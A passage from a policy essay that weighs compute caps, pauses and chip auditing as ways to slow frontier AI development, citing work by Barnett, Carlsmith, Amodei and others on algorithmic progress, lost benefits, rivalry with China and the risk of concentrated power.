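A fixed cap gets weaker as algorithms improve. If developers need only a third of the compute each year for the same result, a regulator who wants to keep capability constant has to cut the cap to a third of its previous level every year. The table starts with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP and shows how many H100s could reach the lowered limit by running at full capacity for a year.

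| Years after the cap begins | Limit needed, in FLOP | H100s that could reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁷ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 11,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,200 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 130 |

At first, inspectors would need to watch only the largest clusters, but after five years they would have to track groups of about 130 chips, which many universities and medium-sized companies could own. Carlsmith (2026) similarly argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that chips that escape an agreement become more dangerous as algorithms improve, and that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than chips. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore recommends treating a training threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, not as a measure of how dangerous a model is.

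The cap might slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it, if algorithmic research needs a lot of compute. Peter Barnett tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each of 36 improvements in training methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models. About half would have been possible under a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

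That weakens the case that a cap on training runs would be enough, but counting improvements treats a small trick and a major breakthrough as equals. If the methods that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find, as Josephson reports, a cap that blocked half the listed improvements could stop much more than half the progress. The methods in the study were also developed without a cap, and researchers who couldn't run large experiments might get better at learning from small ones.

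It is also unknown how much safer the world would become during the delay a cap created. In Gan's main scenario, a year's pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent if safety research is productive, and hardly changes it if researchers learn nothing. If the two cases are equally likely, the chance of catastrophe with a pause is about 58 per cent, so the pause is still worth having. But a cap would waste most of the delay if it freed chips without leading anyone to do more safety work.

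### Lost benefits and unwilling rivals

Slowing AI would delay any good it could do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. If he is right, a year's delay could lead to many deaths. He still favours slowing down because he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

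What people would lose depends on what the limit restricts. A hospital might lose access to AI that already works if the limit were on chips. It would probably gain under Larsen and Dean's plan, because companies would have more chips for customers, but it would wait longer for a model that could find a new drug. Researchers can't yet say how many cures depend on better models and how many on using present ones more widely.

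Rivals who carry on are a more serious obstacle. The best Chinese open-weight models are only about three months behind, so a year's delay in the United States alone could erase the American lead. The follower would slow down without the leader's ideas to copy, but in Gan's example it would still catch up in a year. Trump has cited the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules.

Amodei proposes slowing China down as well. He wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access from China to data centres elsewhere, and stop Chinese companies from stealing American models' weights or training on their answers. A longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful, if they used it for that. But the policy also makes a treaty harder to reach, because China would have to let inspectors count its chips while the United States tried to keep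 it from getting more.

American companies have trouble agreeing even among themselves. After Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would discover how hard it is to bring all the frontier developers together.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, thinks opponents of restraint often avoid the basic argument for it. Safety research takes time, and if people need more time than they have, the next generation of AI could destroy them. In his view, someone who accepts that this could happen but rules out ever slowing down is in effect planning for humanity to die in that case. He therefore wants people to at least "build the brakes", so that they can slow down if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

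This is a good argument for having the option, even for someone who thinks the danger is probably small. It doesn't settle when to use it or whether it will work. An international body that could approve safe progress as well as forbid dangerous progress might need to see each country's algorithms, and Carlsmith expects governments to resist that. A simple halt would be easier to design, but the participants would soon need to decide how to end it.

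Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because it could let authoritarian states develop powerful AI first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar disagree. Their bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. It would bind companies in the United States, so authoritarian states could still get ahead unless other countries imposed similar limits.

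### Who would control the chips?

Limits on compute could also cause a disaster. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by an expert on AI workloads who advised the American government on chip export controls, argues that whoever enforced strict worldwide limits on compute would control a resource that nearly every business needs, and would need severe powers to do it. A ruler could use that control and those powers to stay in office permanently. The essay argues that this is especially dangerous while democracies are weakening, and that such a future could be worse than no future at all if it contained vast suffering and little liberty.

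The essay also rejects the comparison with uranium. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can track the material without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so telling dangerous computing from harmless computing would mean looking at what people compute. The author spent months searching for a technical way to do this without destroying everyone else's privacy and found none.

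Aguirre's approved lists are a partial answer. They help protect privacy, because a chip can be kept out of a large cluster without anyone reading the program it runs. They protect freedom less well, because somebody still has to write the list, and a regulator that can revoke a chip's licence to stop a rogue AI can also revoke the licences of chips a newspaper uses.

Carlsmith, too, worries most that international restraint would concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian states, but he still thinks people should try hard to make restraint possible. Leaving compute unrestricted wouldn't keep power dispersed either, since a few companies already hold much of the compute.

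How dangerous the rules are depends on how many people they cover and what they let officials do. The essay against draconian measures accepts some export controls and rules that make cloud companies identify their customers. An auditor who checks the logs of a few AI companies has far less power than an official who can switch off any chip in the world. If several countries had to agree before anyone could withdraw a licence, no single government could use the system against its opponents, but the system would also respond more slowly in an emergency.

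This objection gets stronger with time, because a cap requires wider inspection the longer it lasts. A regulator that wanted to hold capability constant could start by inspecting a few giant data centres, but five years later it would have to police roomfuls of chips. A strict limit might therefore be tolerable for a year or two but oppressive after ten.

### Fewer chips, or other uses for them?

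The arguments support redirecting compute more than reducing it. Most of the danger critics describe comes from building more capable systems faster than people can understand them, and a cap on capability research targets that directly. It leaves chips for medicine, forecasting and ordinary customers, and can shift some chips to safety research. Inspectors would also need to watch only the companies that do capability research, which limits the risk of abuse.

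Auditing is worth starting before anyone agrees on a cap. It costs little compared with the chips, it would show whether companies that say they have slowed down have actually done so, and a government would need it to enforce almost any later limit. Its weak point is that capability research can be hard to distinguish from other work, and a few years of audits would show how reliably auditors can tell them apart.

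The case for slowing hardware growth is narrower. Fewer chips would build up during a pause, and the slowdown would help most with dangers that no list of permitted uses can cover, such as a new algorithm that makes every existing data centre far more powerful. But it would also leave fewer chips for harmless users, and if only one country builds fewer data centres, they may just be built abroad instead.

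If an agreement lasted many years, the computing power each company was permitted to use would keep growing with its total, and better algorithms would let each permitted chip do more. The parties would then also have to limit chip production and give somebody the power to enforce that limit.
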